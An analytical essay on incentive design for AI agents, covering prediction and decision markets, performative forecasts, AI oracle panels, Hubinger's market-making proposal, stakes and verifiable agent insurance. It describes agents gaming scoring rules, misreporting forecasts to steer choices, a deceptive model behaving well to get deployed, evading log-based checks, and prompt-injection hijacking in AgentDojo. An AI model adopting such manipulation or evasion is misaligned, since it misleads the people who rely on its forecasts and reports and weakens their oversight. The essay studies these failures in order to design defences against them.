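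The market rewards accuracy about the question asked, which is much narrower than good conduct. An agent that has planted a back door in the payment software can correctly forecast that the patch will pass its tests, and it earns as much as an honest agent with the same forecast. An agent that reads customers' private records to improve its forecasts earns more than one that respects their privacy. If the shop keeps a single account for each agent, an agent can also use money earned by predicting test results to gain influence over security questions, where it may know nothing.

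The shop could open another market on whether a security audit will find a back door. It would have to think of the question first, and the answer would depend on the quality of the audit. If the auditors are going to miss the back door, the market pays forecasters for correctly predicting that the audit will find nothing.

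## Forecasts that influence outcomes, and who settles the market

A shop that uses a market price to decide whether to review a patch can change the outcome being forecast. Suppose the shop orders a human review whenever a share in "this patch will cause a serious bug" costs more than 5 cents, and the price is 3 cents. A testing agent finds that the patch is faulty. If it raises the price to 90 cents, the shop reviews and fixes the patch, no bug appears, and the agent loses about $227 (with *b* = $100). If it stops at 4.9 cents, nobody reviews the patch, the bug appears, and the agent earns about $49.

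*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical version of the same problem. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent, and the care cuts their risk from 90 to 20 per cent. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70 per cent. At that forecast the patient gets no extra care and the risk stays at 90 per cent, so the forecast is wrong but still fairly close.

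The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty assumes that the probability of the event is fixed. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, but most later work left it unstated. A forecast that affects the outcome it predicts is called *performative*.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

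Some performative forecasts are accurate and still do harm. Suppose an agent forecasts whether tonight's release will be late. If it says 50 per cent, the staff keep working and the chance of a delay is 50 per cent. If it says 90 per cent, most of them go home and the chance is 90 per cent. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the agent's expected scores are

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33

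The agent does better by making the release late because it gains from anything that makes the event more predictable. It has no preference for lateness itself, since a forecast of 10 per cent that came true would score just as well as one of 90 per cent.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a forecast as honest if it is a *fixed point*, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each prove accurate, so all three are fixed points. But under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster scores best by predicting about 97 per cent. Publishing that forecast would make the true chance of a run about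 94 per cent, so the forecaster would both cause the run and overstate its likelihood.

An agent can earn more by being dishonest even when only one forecast would be accurate. Suppose that each extra percentage point in the forecast of a delay raises the real chance of delay by half a point, and that only a forecast of 60 per cent would be accurate. The agent earns the most by saying about 82 per cent, which makes the real chance 71 per cent. It gives up some accuracy to make the event more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the forecast that earns the most is almost never exactly honest.

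A different scoring rule only partly helps. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-paid forecast as close to a fixed point as the principal likes. But the penalty for an error of a given size must then vary, perhaps from a few cents when the true chance is near one half to millions of dollars when it is near two-thirds. Even then, the forecaster prefers one of the most extreme fixed points. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but only within a particular model of yes-or-no forecasts.

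Oesterheld and colleagues show that a market's equilibrium price is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight, because no single trader can then gain much by influencing the event. But repeated betting tends to concentrate money, as it did in Qian's experiment, and an agent that holds almost all of it would have nearly as much influence as a lone forecaster.

An agent does not have to plan this. Hudson points out that economic competition could favour forecasters that happen to make events more predictable, just as it favours those that predict well.

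### Forecasts that choose an action

The shop could instead ask how likely a bug is if it reviews the patch and how likely if it doesn't. Each forecast assumes a particular reaction from the shop, so it can no longer affect the event by changing that reaction. A *decision market*, which Hanson also proposed, runs a separate market for each action and uses the prices to choose one. In the simplest version, the shop settles the bets on the chosen action and cancels the rest, since nobody will learn what the other actions would have led to.

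This creates a new reason to lie, because the forecasts now determine which of them will be scored. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). In the shop's version, patch A has a 50 per cent chance of working, patch B has a 25 per cent chance, and the shop installs whichever patch the forecasts favour. An honest agent gets A installed and has an expected score of −0.69. If the agent instead claims that A has only a 20 per cent chance, the shop installs B, and the agent's honest forecast for B has an expected score of −0.56. The agent scores better by getting the worse patch installed, because that patch's outcome is easier to predict.

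Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem is unavoidable with one forecaster if the principal always picks the best-looking action and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. Hudson describes a way around this result in which the principal lets the expert choose the action and pays it a share of the value the principal gets. The principal must then put a value on every possible outcome, which is often the hardest part of the problem.

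Another solution is to choose at random. Wang (2023), in *Decision Markets Implementations*, a doctoral thesis at Massey University, describes a design by Chen, Kash and others in which every action has some chance of being chosen. The principal divides each payment by the probability of the action it chose. If *φ* is the probability of choosing an action and *s* is the expected score of the forecast for it, that forecast contributes

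*φ* × (*s* / *φ*) = *s*

to the agent's expected payment. The probability cancels out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Each forecast earns what it would have earned in an ordinary prediction market, where honesty is best. If the agent still claims that patch A has a 20 per cent chance of working, its expected score falls by 0.22. The agents don't even need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that none of them is zero.

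This honesty has three costs for the shop:

- **Worse choices.** If the shop installs the worse-looking patch 10 per cent of the time, its average chance of a working patch falls from 50 to 47.5 per cent.
- **Larger payments.** A market that could normally cost the shop at most $69 could cost $693 if the shop chooses an action that had a 10 per cent chance, and $6,931 if the chance was 1 per cent. Making bad choices rarer therefore makes the worst case more expensive.
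- **Commitment.** The shop must really install the worse-looking patch when the draw requires it. Wang gives the example of a doctor who would have to give a patient the treatment that the forecasts say is worse.

Agents can also lose more, since the division magnifies penalties as well as rewards. Wang shows that if agents trade shares and pay for them in advance, their maximum losses no longer depend on the probabilities. The principal then bears the risk, but could pay an outside insurer to take some of it.

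### What learning agents did

Wang also tested agents that learned from the payments, each a small program that adjusted 12 numerical weights. The principal had to choose between two urns and wanted a "red" one, in which two-thirds of the balls were red. In a "blue" urn, one-third were. Each agent privately drew one ball from one of the urns, then revised the previous agent's forecast for both. The principal chose the urn that was forecast as more likely to be red 90 per cent of the time, and paid the logarithmic score divided by the probability of the choice.

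Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents all learned to forecast almost as accurately as a perfect calculation from all the draws. They did as well as a single program that saw every draw, although no agent revealed its own. Training time grew with the number of draws for the single program but not for the groups.

Wang then had the principal always choose the better-looking urn. With one agent and one draw, most runs still produced honest forecasts, but in some the agent drew a red ball and learned to understate the other urn's chances. It was rewarded for improving the forecast and had information about only the urn it had drawn from, so it gained by getting that urn chosen.

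With three agents, the first learned to overstate the chances of both urns. The other two corrected these forecasts, and the final forecasts were accurate, but the first agent earned far more than the others. The principal chose about as well as it could, but if the agents had had separate owners, most of the money would have gone to the first agent's owner.

These results may understate how much agents would lie. The programs learned through small adjustments, so they had trouble discovering lies that help only if they are large. For example, an agent that had drawn a blue ball could also have gained by understating its forecast for the other urn, but only if it did so by enough to change the choice, and none learned to do this. A language model that can read the payment rule might find such a lie by reasoning.

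Wang also proposes avoiding random choices by having agents forecast a related fact that the principal can observe whichever option it chooses. The shop could privately run a quick test on each patch and pay the agents for predicting the results. It could then always install the better patch, because its choice would not affect anyone's payment. In simulations, this worked about as well as a calculation that used all the agents' information. The test must help predict how the patch will really perform, and the agents must not see or influence the result.

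### Forecasters in competition

Hudson's method still chooses the option that looks best, but gives each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, this is the difference between their scores, so one agent's gain is always the other's loss. If the shop installs a patch whose performance is easy to predict, both agents' scores rise by the same amount and the difference stays at zero, so neither has a reason to steer the choice.

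The shop also needs a rule for combining conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the shop uses the most favourable forecast given for each action. Suppose one agent again claims that patch A has a 20 per cent chance of working, while the other honestly says 50 per cent. The shop still installs A, and the liar expects to lose 0.22 to its rival. If an agent claims that B has a 60 per cent chance, the shop installs B, but the liar expects to lose 0.25 because its rival's forecast for B was more accurate.

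Hudson proves that with at least two forecasters, the principal chooses its preferred action in every equilibrium, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this whatever the principal's preferences. The forecasts for rejected actions may still be somewhat inaccurate. To make those honest too, the principal can randomise, but only among actions it would be willing to take.

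The main assumption is that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. This is a serious limit for a market whose agents know different things. An agent that knows more than its rival about patch B but not about patch A can expect to win only if the shop installs B, so it has a reason to promote B, much like the agent in Wang's experiment that wanted its own urn chosen.

Paying the forecasters is another difficulty. In equilibrium, each expects to earn nothing, so an owner with computing costs would take part only for a separate fee. If the same owner runs both forecasters, their payoffs add up to zero whatever they forecast, so the owner has no financial reason to make either of them honest.

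Hudson tested the idea by training small models to forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. The training deliberately let the models learn how their forecasts changed the principal's choice. Models trained on their own accuracy became better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but worse at predicting outcomes across all the actions, and the principal's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the principal's results kept improving.

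In a second experiment, zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The most effective version compared two slightly different forecasts from the same model. It worked better than removing the reward for manipulation, a mildly encouraging result for cases where forecasters disagree.

### Deciding what happened

All these payments depend on someone establishing the outcome. Rerunning the shop's tests gives a clear answer, but whether a bug was "serious" is a matter of judgement. If a panel decides, the agents are paid for predicting its decision. Suppose an agent believes there is an 80 per cent chance that a release is clean, and the panel misjudges 17 per cent of clean releases and 17 per cent of faulty ones. The agent earns the most by forecasting about 70 per cent (0.80 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.17), which is the chance that the panel will *call* the release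 clean.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether panels of language models can settle prediction market questions. A panel of GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B judged 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a public prediction market whose own rulings served as the correct answers. All three models received the same search results for each question.

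| Method | Settled correctly |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read one another's reasoning | 76.1% |

The best panel settled only about 12 more questions correctly than the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91 per cent of the time. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77 per cent of cases. On one question about whether the S&P 500 had reached a certain level, the search found only old forecasts. All three models took the lack of later reports as evidence that the index had not reached that level, although it had.

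In Kota's debate, only 88 of 3,567 answers changed after the models read one another's reasoning, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. These counts do not support Kota's explanation that the debate did poorly because confident models talked others out of correct answers. Almost all of the gap must have been there in the first round, before the debate began. The debating models had their own set of prompts, which may explain the gap.

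When the three models voted independently and split, the majority was right only 58 per cent of the time. When they agreed and their average confidence was high, which happened on 47 per cent of the questions, they were right 97.9 per cent of the time. A shop could settle those questions automatically and send the rest to a person. However, Kota chose the confidence threshold using the same questions, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on new ones. None of the three models was among the strongest available in 2026. Better models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they could still all make the same ones.

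### Voters with something to lose

Some systems give the people or agents who settle a question a financial reason to be careful. Kota describes UMA's system, which is used by Polymarket, a large prediction market. Someone proposes an answer and backs it with a deposit. The answer stands if nobody disputes it within a set period of between two hours and two days. Only about 1.5 per cent of proposals are disputed. Holders of UMA's cryptocurrency settle these by secret vote, and those who vote incorrectly lose part of their stake, a penalty known as slashing.

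*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for checking the written reasoning of language models. It splits the reasoning into steps and sends them to auditors, which may be ordinary programs, language models or people. In the paper's example, an auditor gains 6 units for a correct vote and may lose 8 for an incorrect one, with a probability of up to 50 per cent if its record is poor. An honest person who is wrong 30 per cent of the time still earns at least 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8, or 3 units per vote on average. Someone who always votes incorrectly loses an average of 4 units per vote.

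These figures depend on the system being able to tell which votes are correct, but a system that could always do that would not need the vote. The obvious substitute is to count a vote as correct when it agrees with the majority, which means voters are paid for matching the majority rather than for being right.

Suppose a testing agent reports that it ran every test. One voter has read the logs and is 90 per cent sure that the report is false. It also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other voters, who have read only the summary, will accept the report. With the payments above and an even chance of a penalty, the voter's expected earnings are

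Reject the report: 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = −2

Accept the report: 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4

The voter does better by accepting a report it believes is false, and its 90 per cent confidence does not enter the calculation. If the other voters reason the same way, they may all accept the report because each expects the others to. Secret voting stops them from copying one another's votes but not from guessing what the majority will say, which voters running on the same model can do especially well.

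Economists have designed better payment rules for cases where nobody can check the answer. Wang describes *peer prediction*, which pays people according to how their reports relate to those of others who have seen something similar. If they judge many similar tasks, the rule can reward agreement on a particular task and penalise agreement that comes from always giving the same answer. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, though it may not be the only one. The shop could also rerun the tests for a random sample of reports and pay voters according to the results.

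A settlement system can also use prices from the market it settles. UMA's experimental AI system, OOTruthBot, compares its answers with live Polymarket prices to catch mistakes. According to Kota, it can also answer "Too Early" instead of guessing when there is too little evidence. But if a price can affect the ruling, a trader that moves the price may be able to influence whether its own bet pays.

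### A market in someone's final opinion

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a way for a person to get reliable answers from AI systems that know more than the person does. It uses a prediction market on what that person will eventually think. Influence over the outcome is usually a defect in a prediction market, but here it is the purpose of the design.

There are three roles. A model called the market maker predicts the person's final opinion. A second model, the trader, tries to change it by presenting arguments and evidence. The person is the judge. For a yes-or-no question, the training works as follows:

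1. The market maker states the probability that the person will end up answering yes.
2. The trader, which can query the market maker, produces the argument that would move the person's opinion furthest from this prediction.
3. The market maker reads the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing.
5. The person reads the arguments and gives an opinion, and the training rewards the market maker for having predicted it accurately at each step.

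Suppose the question is whether the shop should release a patch. The market maker first predicts a 70 per cent chance that the head of engineering will say yes. The trader presents a failed test, and the prediction drops to 20 per cent. The trader then shows that the test was out of date, and the prediction rises to 75 per cent. If no further argument would move it much, 75 per cent is the answer.

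A stable prediction is supposed to reflect what the person would think after hearing every relevant argument, because the trader would have used any argument that could still change the person's mind. After training, the market maker should be able to anticipate the arguments and give the final answer immediately, so the developer keeps the market maker and discards the trader. Hubinger compares this with *debate*, an earlier proposal in which two models argue for opposing answers. The market should account for every persuasive position, not only the two the debaters chose.

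The trader must care only about its current step. Otherwise it could earn more by releasing its information in many small pieces and collecting a reward for each change of opinion. Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage, because it should be easier to check whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans. The market maker must also care only about its current step, because its published predictions could influence the person whose opinion it is predicting.

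Even if the training works perfectly, it yields an opinion, which may be wrong. Hubinger acknowledges that people might find some false arguments more convincing than any true ones. The proposed safeguard lets the trader question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings, so that it can profit by exposing their lies.

Others questioned whether the predictions would ever settle. In one example from the discussion of the proposal, a person wants to know how many of a large number of coins landed heads but can look at only one at a time. The person's estimate is the number of heads seen so far plus half the remaining coins, so each coin the trader reveals shifts it by half a coin. Because the trader can keep earning rewards this way, it has little reason to help the market maker reach the right answer early. Hubinger replied that a trader that plans around the market maker's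 reaction to its strategy is not short-sighted in the required sense. But nobody had shown how to train a model to be short-sighted this way.

Another dispute was about hard questions. If a person can add only two numbers at a time, checking the sum of a thousand numbers takes about a thousand steps. In a debate, the person can check just the part of the calculation that the debaters disagree about. Hubinger answered that the trader could cite the market maker's own predictions for each half of the list, so the person would need to add only two numbers. This works if every question breaks down into simpler ones that the person can eventually check. Otherwise, two wrong predictions could each serve as evidence for the other.

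The most serious objection is that the market maker, which is the model the developer keeps, could be *deceptive*, predicting well in training only so that it is deployed. Hubinger points out that questioning the trader does nothing to prevent this. The proposal therefore adds a check in which a person, with the market maker's help, looks for signs that either model is planning beyond the current step. Hubinger later replied that unless such checks worked, most training setups of this kind would probably produce a deceptive model, or at least not the intended one.

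### An implementation without money

In *From Competition to Coordination* (November 2025), Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues built a simplified version. The same language model played the market maker and the trader, and there was no human judge. No money changed hands, and the researchers did not train the models on the results. The market maker gave an answer with a probability, the trader argued against it, and the market maker answered again. The exchange ended when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another, or after ten answers.

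The researchers compared the market maker's last answer with its first on five sets of questions with known answers. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each model family.

| Questions | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
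| Basic moral judgements (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Justice (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Qwen 14B gained 20 points on the justice questions, and Llama 70B gained 17 on common misconceptions. OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, both became less accurate on four of the five sets. Medium-sized models generally gained the most. Gho and colleagues suggest that these models are capable enough to use the arguments but get enough wrong at first to have room to improve.

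It is unclear how much of the gain came from the market structure. The last answer used much more computing than the first, and a model might also improve if simply asked to reconsider several times. Gho and colleagues report that their method was up to 8 percentage points more accurate than debate, which is better evidence that the structure matters, although the margin was smaller in some cases.

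The experiment did not test the parts of Hubinger's proposal that matter most for safety. The market maker gave its own opinion instead of predicting a person's final opinion. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both models took part in good faith, though they acknowledged that a trader told to move the prediction as far as possible may use deceptive arguments.

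## Stakes that an agent or its owner can lose

Paying for accurate forecasts does not deter an agent from planting a back door in the shop's payment software. For the agent to lose something by planting one, the shop has to penalize the act itself.

Slashing, one such penalty, takes some or all of the owner's stake once someone establishes that the agent broke a stated rule. The rule can be anything that someone can check afterwards, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the company or coordinating bids with rivals.

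Other arrangements also make misconduct costly, but they put different things at risk:

| Arrangement | What a violation costs the owner | Who holds the money beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | Some or all of the deposit | A third party, or a program that locks it |
| Fine | Whatever the authorities can collect | The owner |
| Withheld pay | The fee for the job | The client or a third party |
| Insurance | Perhaps a higher premium later | The insurer, which pays the victim |
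| Reputation | Future business | Nobody, because the business does not exist yet |

A $5,000 fine is hard to collect if the owner has closed its company by the time a court orders payment. Withholding pay avoids this problem, but an agent paid $4 for a code review can lose only $4, however much damage the review allows. A stake deposited before the work starts can be larger than the fee, and it can be taken without pursuing the owner.

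### How large a stake must be

Suppose that breaking a rule gains the owner an amount *g*. A check catches a violation with probability *q*, but it also wrongly reports a violation in an honest run with probability *f*. If the owner has staked *S*, it expects to make *g* − *qS* by cheating and to lose *fS* by being honest. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when −*fS* ≥ *g* − *qS*, or

(*q* − *f*)*S* ≥ *g*

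The false-alarm rate matters because an owner that may lose its stake even when the run is honest has less reason to behave. If the check flags honest and dishonest runs equally often, *q* − *f* is zero and no stake is large enough to deter dishonesty.

The participation constraint limits how large the stake can be. An honest owner must earn enough from each job to cover its computing, its average loss of *fS* to false alarms and the cost of locking up the stake. Suppose cheating would gain $100, and the check catches half of violations and flags 10 per cent of honest runs. The stake must then be at least $250 to deter cheating, and false alarms cost an honest owner an average of $25 a job. If the stake is locked up for 30 days and could have earned 8 per cent a year elsewhere, the owner loses about another $1.64.

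The amount of locked capital grows with the number of jobs. An owner that does 100 jobs a day would have 3,000 stakes outstanding, or $750,000. It could instead use one $250 deposit to cover all of them, but an agent that cheated on ten jobs at once would then gain $1,000 and lose at most $250.

### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a stake for companies that provide agents to users. Despite the name, no insurer pools the risk. The provider, which is the owner here, puts up its own money, and a user whose agent breaks a promise receives it. For an email assistant, the scheme works as follows:

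1. The provider writes a *promise* that software can check, such as "the assistant emails only people on this list", and states how much it will pay for a breach.
2. It deposits a reserve in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money only under fixed conditions. The contract also stores a *hash* of the promise, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if the provider changed the wording.
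3. While the assistant works, recording software logs each tool it uses, with the inputs and the reported result. After every entry, the software signs a hash of the log so far and sends it to the user. It also posts hashes to the blockchain from time to time.
4. A user who suspects a breach files a challenge and posts a bond. The contract sets aside one payout from the reserve.
5. The provider has three days to send the full log to an independent verifier, which compares it with the hashes and applies the rule. If the log is late, missing or altered, the provider loses.
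6. If the verifier finds a breach, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise, the provider receives the bond.

The researchers tested the process with 16 challenges on a live blockchain. In two of them, the provider had deleted a forbidden action from its log before posting any hash of it. Only the user who had a signed hash won, so signed hashes protect users from a provider that edits its own evidence. Recording and posting a session cost less than one cent.

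Stakes do not protect users from a provider that never records the evidence. Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installs the recording software correctly at every point where the agent acts, and that the agent cannot bypass it. But the provider loses money when the recorder works, so an outside audit of the installation would be worth paying for.

Hua and colleagues then applied the checks to recorded runs from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, emails and web pages contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. In τ³-bench, agents serve airline and shop customers, and in ClawsBench they do office tasks.

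| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation | Detected from original records | Detected from fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 94.4% | Not tested |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 91.9% | Not tested |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 16.3% | 62.6% |
| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 19.2% | 57.6% |
| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

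The overall figure for fuller records reuses the original AgentDojo results. The checks also raised false alarms in 6.7 per cent of the 298 runs without a violation, and 7.4 per cent with the fuller records.

Fuller records helped because customers in τ³-bench had given consent in ordinary conversation, which a fixed rule cannot interpret. The researchers added a tool that prompts the customer to approve an exact action and logs the answer. Most false alarms had a similar cause. In one, a user asked the assistant to email hotel details to his wife and typed her address in the request. The check flagged the email the assistant sent because her address was not on the list.

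These rates give a rough idea of the stakes a provider would need. Suppose a violation is worth $1,000 to the provider. With the original records, the payout must be at least $1,000 / (0.636 − 0.067), or about $1,760, and an honest provider loses about $118 a run to false alarms. With the fuller records, the payout falls to about $1,380 and the honest provider's loss to about $102, which is still more than most email assistants earn in a session.

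That calculation assumes that someone checks every run, but in practice a user must first notice a problem. Suppose users challenge half of the runs with violations and one in 20 of the honest ones. With the original records, the payout must rise to about $3,180, but an honest provider then loses only about $11 a run, far less than if every run were checked. With this payout, however, a user who challenged every honest run would profit from the false alarms unless the bond exceeded about $230, and a bond that large could also deter real victims from challenging.

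### Violators who choose where to cheat

The check would catch a strategic violator less often than these averages suggest. The agents in the benchmarks broke rules by mistake or because an attacker had tricked them, and nobody was trying to evade this check. An owner that knows the promises can choose the violation that the check is least likely to catch.

In customer service, for example, the original records revealed only 16.3 per cent of GLM-4.7-Flash's violating runs. A $1,760 payout would therefore cost a violator about $286 on average, far less than the $1,000 gain. Even with no false alarms, the payout would have to be about $6,150 to cancel that gain. An agent can further reduce its risk of being caught by acting through a command line, because the log shows the command but not everything the command did. A promise can require the user to approve each exact command, but the user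 may not foresee its effects either. Hua and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder name wrong in a delete command and ran it on the user's home directory.

The averages also depend heavily on AgentDojo, which supplied 60 per cent of the violating runs. One of its promises banned the phishing link that an attacker wanted the agent to send, and a provider would rarely know that link in advance. The ClawsBench figures are uncertain because a panel of three language models decided which runs contained violations, and in a sample of 30 it found only one of the five violating runs that human reviewers had identified.

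A user may also trick an agent into breaking a promise and then claim the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever anyone tells it. The risk gives providers a reason to use agents that are hard to trick, but a well-meaning provider whose agent is easy to trick could lose far more than one would expect from the false-alarm rate.

A dishonest provider can use the same trick on itself, causing violations in its own sessions and claiming the whole reserve before any real victim files. Anyone can see on the blockchain that the reserve is gone, so the provider can do this only once before it loses its reputation. How much that matters depends on what the reputation was worth and how easily the provider can start again.

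### Reputation as a temptation

A good reputation attracts business, so an agent that has one loses more if it is caught misbehaving. It can also steal more, because customers trust it with larger sums. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) work out which effect is stronger, with markets built on two proposed standards for the Ethereum blockchain, ERC-8004 and ERC-8183, in mind.

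ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, sets up three public registries. One gives each agent an identity and shows which blockchain address controls it. Another collects customers' feedback, which each marketplace can turn into a score in its own way. The third stores outside evidence about the agent, such as a proof that it ran a particular program. The registries don't require the person or company behind an agent to be named, so an owner can abandon an identity with a bad reputation and register a new one.

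*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, describes how a client can pay an agent. The client locks the fee in a smart contract, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator named at the start either releases the fee to the agent or refunds it to the client. The agent's stake is withheld pay, since its owner deposits nothing. The evaluator's decision is final, and the client may act as evaluator, so a dishonest client could reject good work and take back the fee. For high-value jobs, the standard advises using reputation or stakes to guard against dishonest evaluators.

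Withholding an agent's pay may do little to protect the client. In one example, a client hires an agent to exchange one digital currency for another, and the contract gives the agent the client's money before the agent has deposited anything in return. If the agent keeps the money, the client gets back only the fee when the job expires.

In the model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent chooses in each round between serving its customers honestly and stealing part of the money they have entrusted to it. If it steals, it loses its business and restarts with a poor reputation. In their main numerical example, the agent earns a fee of 6 per cent of the money it handles, or it can steal 70 per cent. Suppose it costs $50 to restart, a new identity handles $10 a round, and the owner values income in the next round at 90 per cent of income now. If reputations change so slowly that an honest agent's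 business stays constant, the two choices are worth the following amounts:

| Money handled per round | Staying honest forever | Stealing once, then restarting |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $60 | $25 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $655 |

The little-known agent stays honest while the trusted one steals, because the gain from stealing grows with the amount of business an agent has. Each dollar of business brings an honest agent 60 cents in present and future fees, but it brings a thief 70 cents. The $50 cost of restarting therefore deters theft only while the agent handles less than about $446 a round.

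Even that protection fails if agents can easily get new identities. If restarting were free, the $100 agent would steal $70 at once and then $7 in every later round, each time under a new name. That is worth $133, compared with $60 for honesty. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) suggests that agents stake identity certificates they cannot transfer. The idea is untested, and it would help only if a replacement certificate were hard to get.

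A marketplace can stop an agent from using its old record to win work, even when it cannot stop the owner from coming back. Gatta and colleagues find that forcing a thief to restart generally deters theft better than letting it continue under a damaged identity. An agent with thousands of past jobs keeps some of its business after one bad rating, so it loses less than it would by starting over.

### When a stake costs too much to lock up

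A thief loses its reputation as well as its stake, so the stake can be smaller than if it were the only penalty. Suppose the marketplace requires a stake of 8 cents for each dollar an agent handles, and locking up a dollar costs the owner 3 cents a round. For the $1,000 agent, honesty is now worth $576 and stealing $575, so an $80 stake is just enough to deter theft. Deterring an owner that cared only about the current round would take a stake of about $608. These figures assume that every theft is detected. A lower detection rate would weaken both penalties.

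More generally, let *θ* be the share of business the agent can steal, *k* its fee, *s* the stake per dollar of business, *a* the cost of locking up a dollar for one round, and *β* the weight the owner gives to income one round later. When reputations change very slowly, a better reputation makes stealing more tempting if

*θ* − *s* > (*k* − *as*) / (1 − *β*)

The left side is what a thief keeps from each dollar of business after losing its stake, and the right side is what that dollar of business is worth to an honest agent, now and in the future.

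A larger stake lowers the payoffs from both stealing and honesty. A thief loses each staked dollar once, while an honest agent pays to lock it up in every round. If locking up a dollar costs 3 cents a round and *β* is 0.9, the honest agent's cost totals 30 cents, so a larger stake hurts the thief more. At 7.5 cents a round and a *β* of 0.95, the cost totals $1.50, so a larger stake makes stealing relatively more attractive for agents with a lot of business.

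A larger stake can make stealing more tempting for some agents, but it need not lead any of them to steal. Gatta and colleagues prove that in the limit where reputations barely change, a larger stake never makes stealing profitable at a reputation where honesty was the better choice, provided that honest work still earns more than the stake costs. The agents whose temptation rises had enough future income to stay honest anyway. If locking up the stake costs more than the fees bring in, the proof no longer applies, and honest owners would have little reason to stay in the market.

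A larger stake also lowers quality, even among agents that never steal. It makes extra business less profitable, so they put less effort into earning a good reputation. A marketplace should therefore use the smallest stake that prevents theft, and it could reduce the cost to honest owners by paying interest on the deposit, as some prediction markets do on bets.

### Owners who cannot pay

No stake can exceed what the owner can put up. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the same difficulty for people and firms that cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of harm will treat the liability as if it were $30,000, because that is all a court can take. At the detection and false-alarm rates from the original records in verifiable agent insurance, staking the full $30,000 would deter misconduct that gains up to about $17,000.

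Owners with limited wealth take on dangerous work too readily, because part of the possible loss falls on others, and they take too little care while doing it. How much care they take depends partly on what triggers the penalty. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of destroying a customer's database, a loss of $100,000. Checks that cost the owner $280 would reduce the chance to 0.1 per cent. The checks are well worth doing, because they prevent $900 of harm on average.

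If the owner has $30,000 and must pay for every accident (*strict liability*), the $280 checks save it only 0.9 per cent of $30,000, or $270, on average, so it skips them. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only for accidents that happen when it has skipped the checks. Skipping them then costs $300 on average, so the owner spends the $280 and avoids all liability. Verifiable agent insurance resembles the negligence rule, since a provider that keeps its promises owes nothing even if the user suffers a loss. A small stake can therefore achieve more when the owner can lose it only by skipping specified precautions, as long as someone knows which precautions to specify.

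A compulsory stake also works as a minimum-wealth requirement, which excludes some people. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but causes about $100,000 on average. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could pay the $100,000 and might have been reasonably careful. Shavell (2005) returns to this trade-off in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. In a market for agents, a large stake could exclude small developers whose agents are as safe as anyone's.

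Compulsory insurance requires less wealth, since the owner pays a premium based on the average loss. An owner with $30,000 would be unlikely to buy $100,000 of cover voluntarily, because 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. If the law requires cover, the owner faces the full average cost of its work and has a reason to turn down jobs that are too dangerous.

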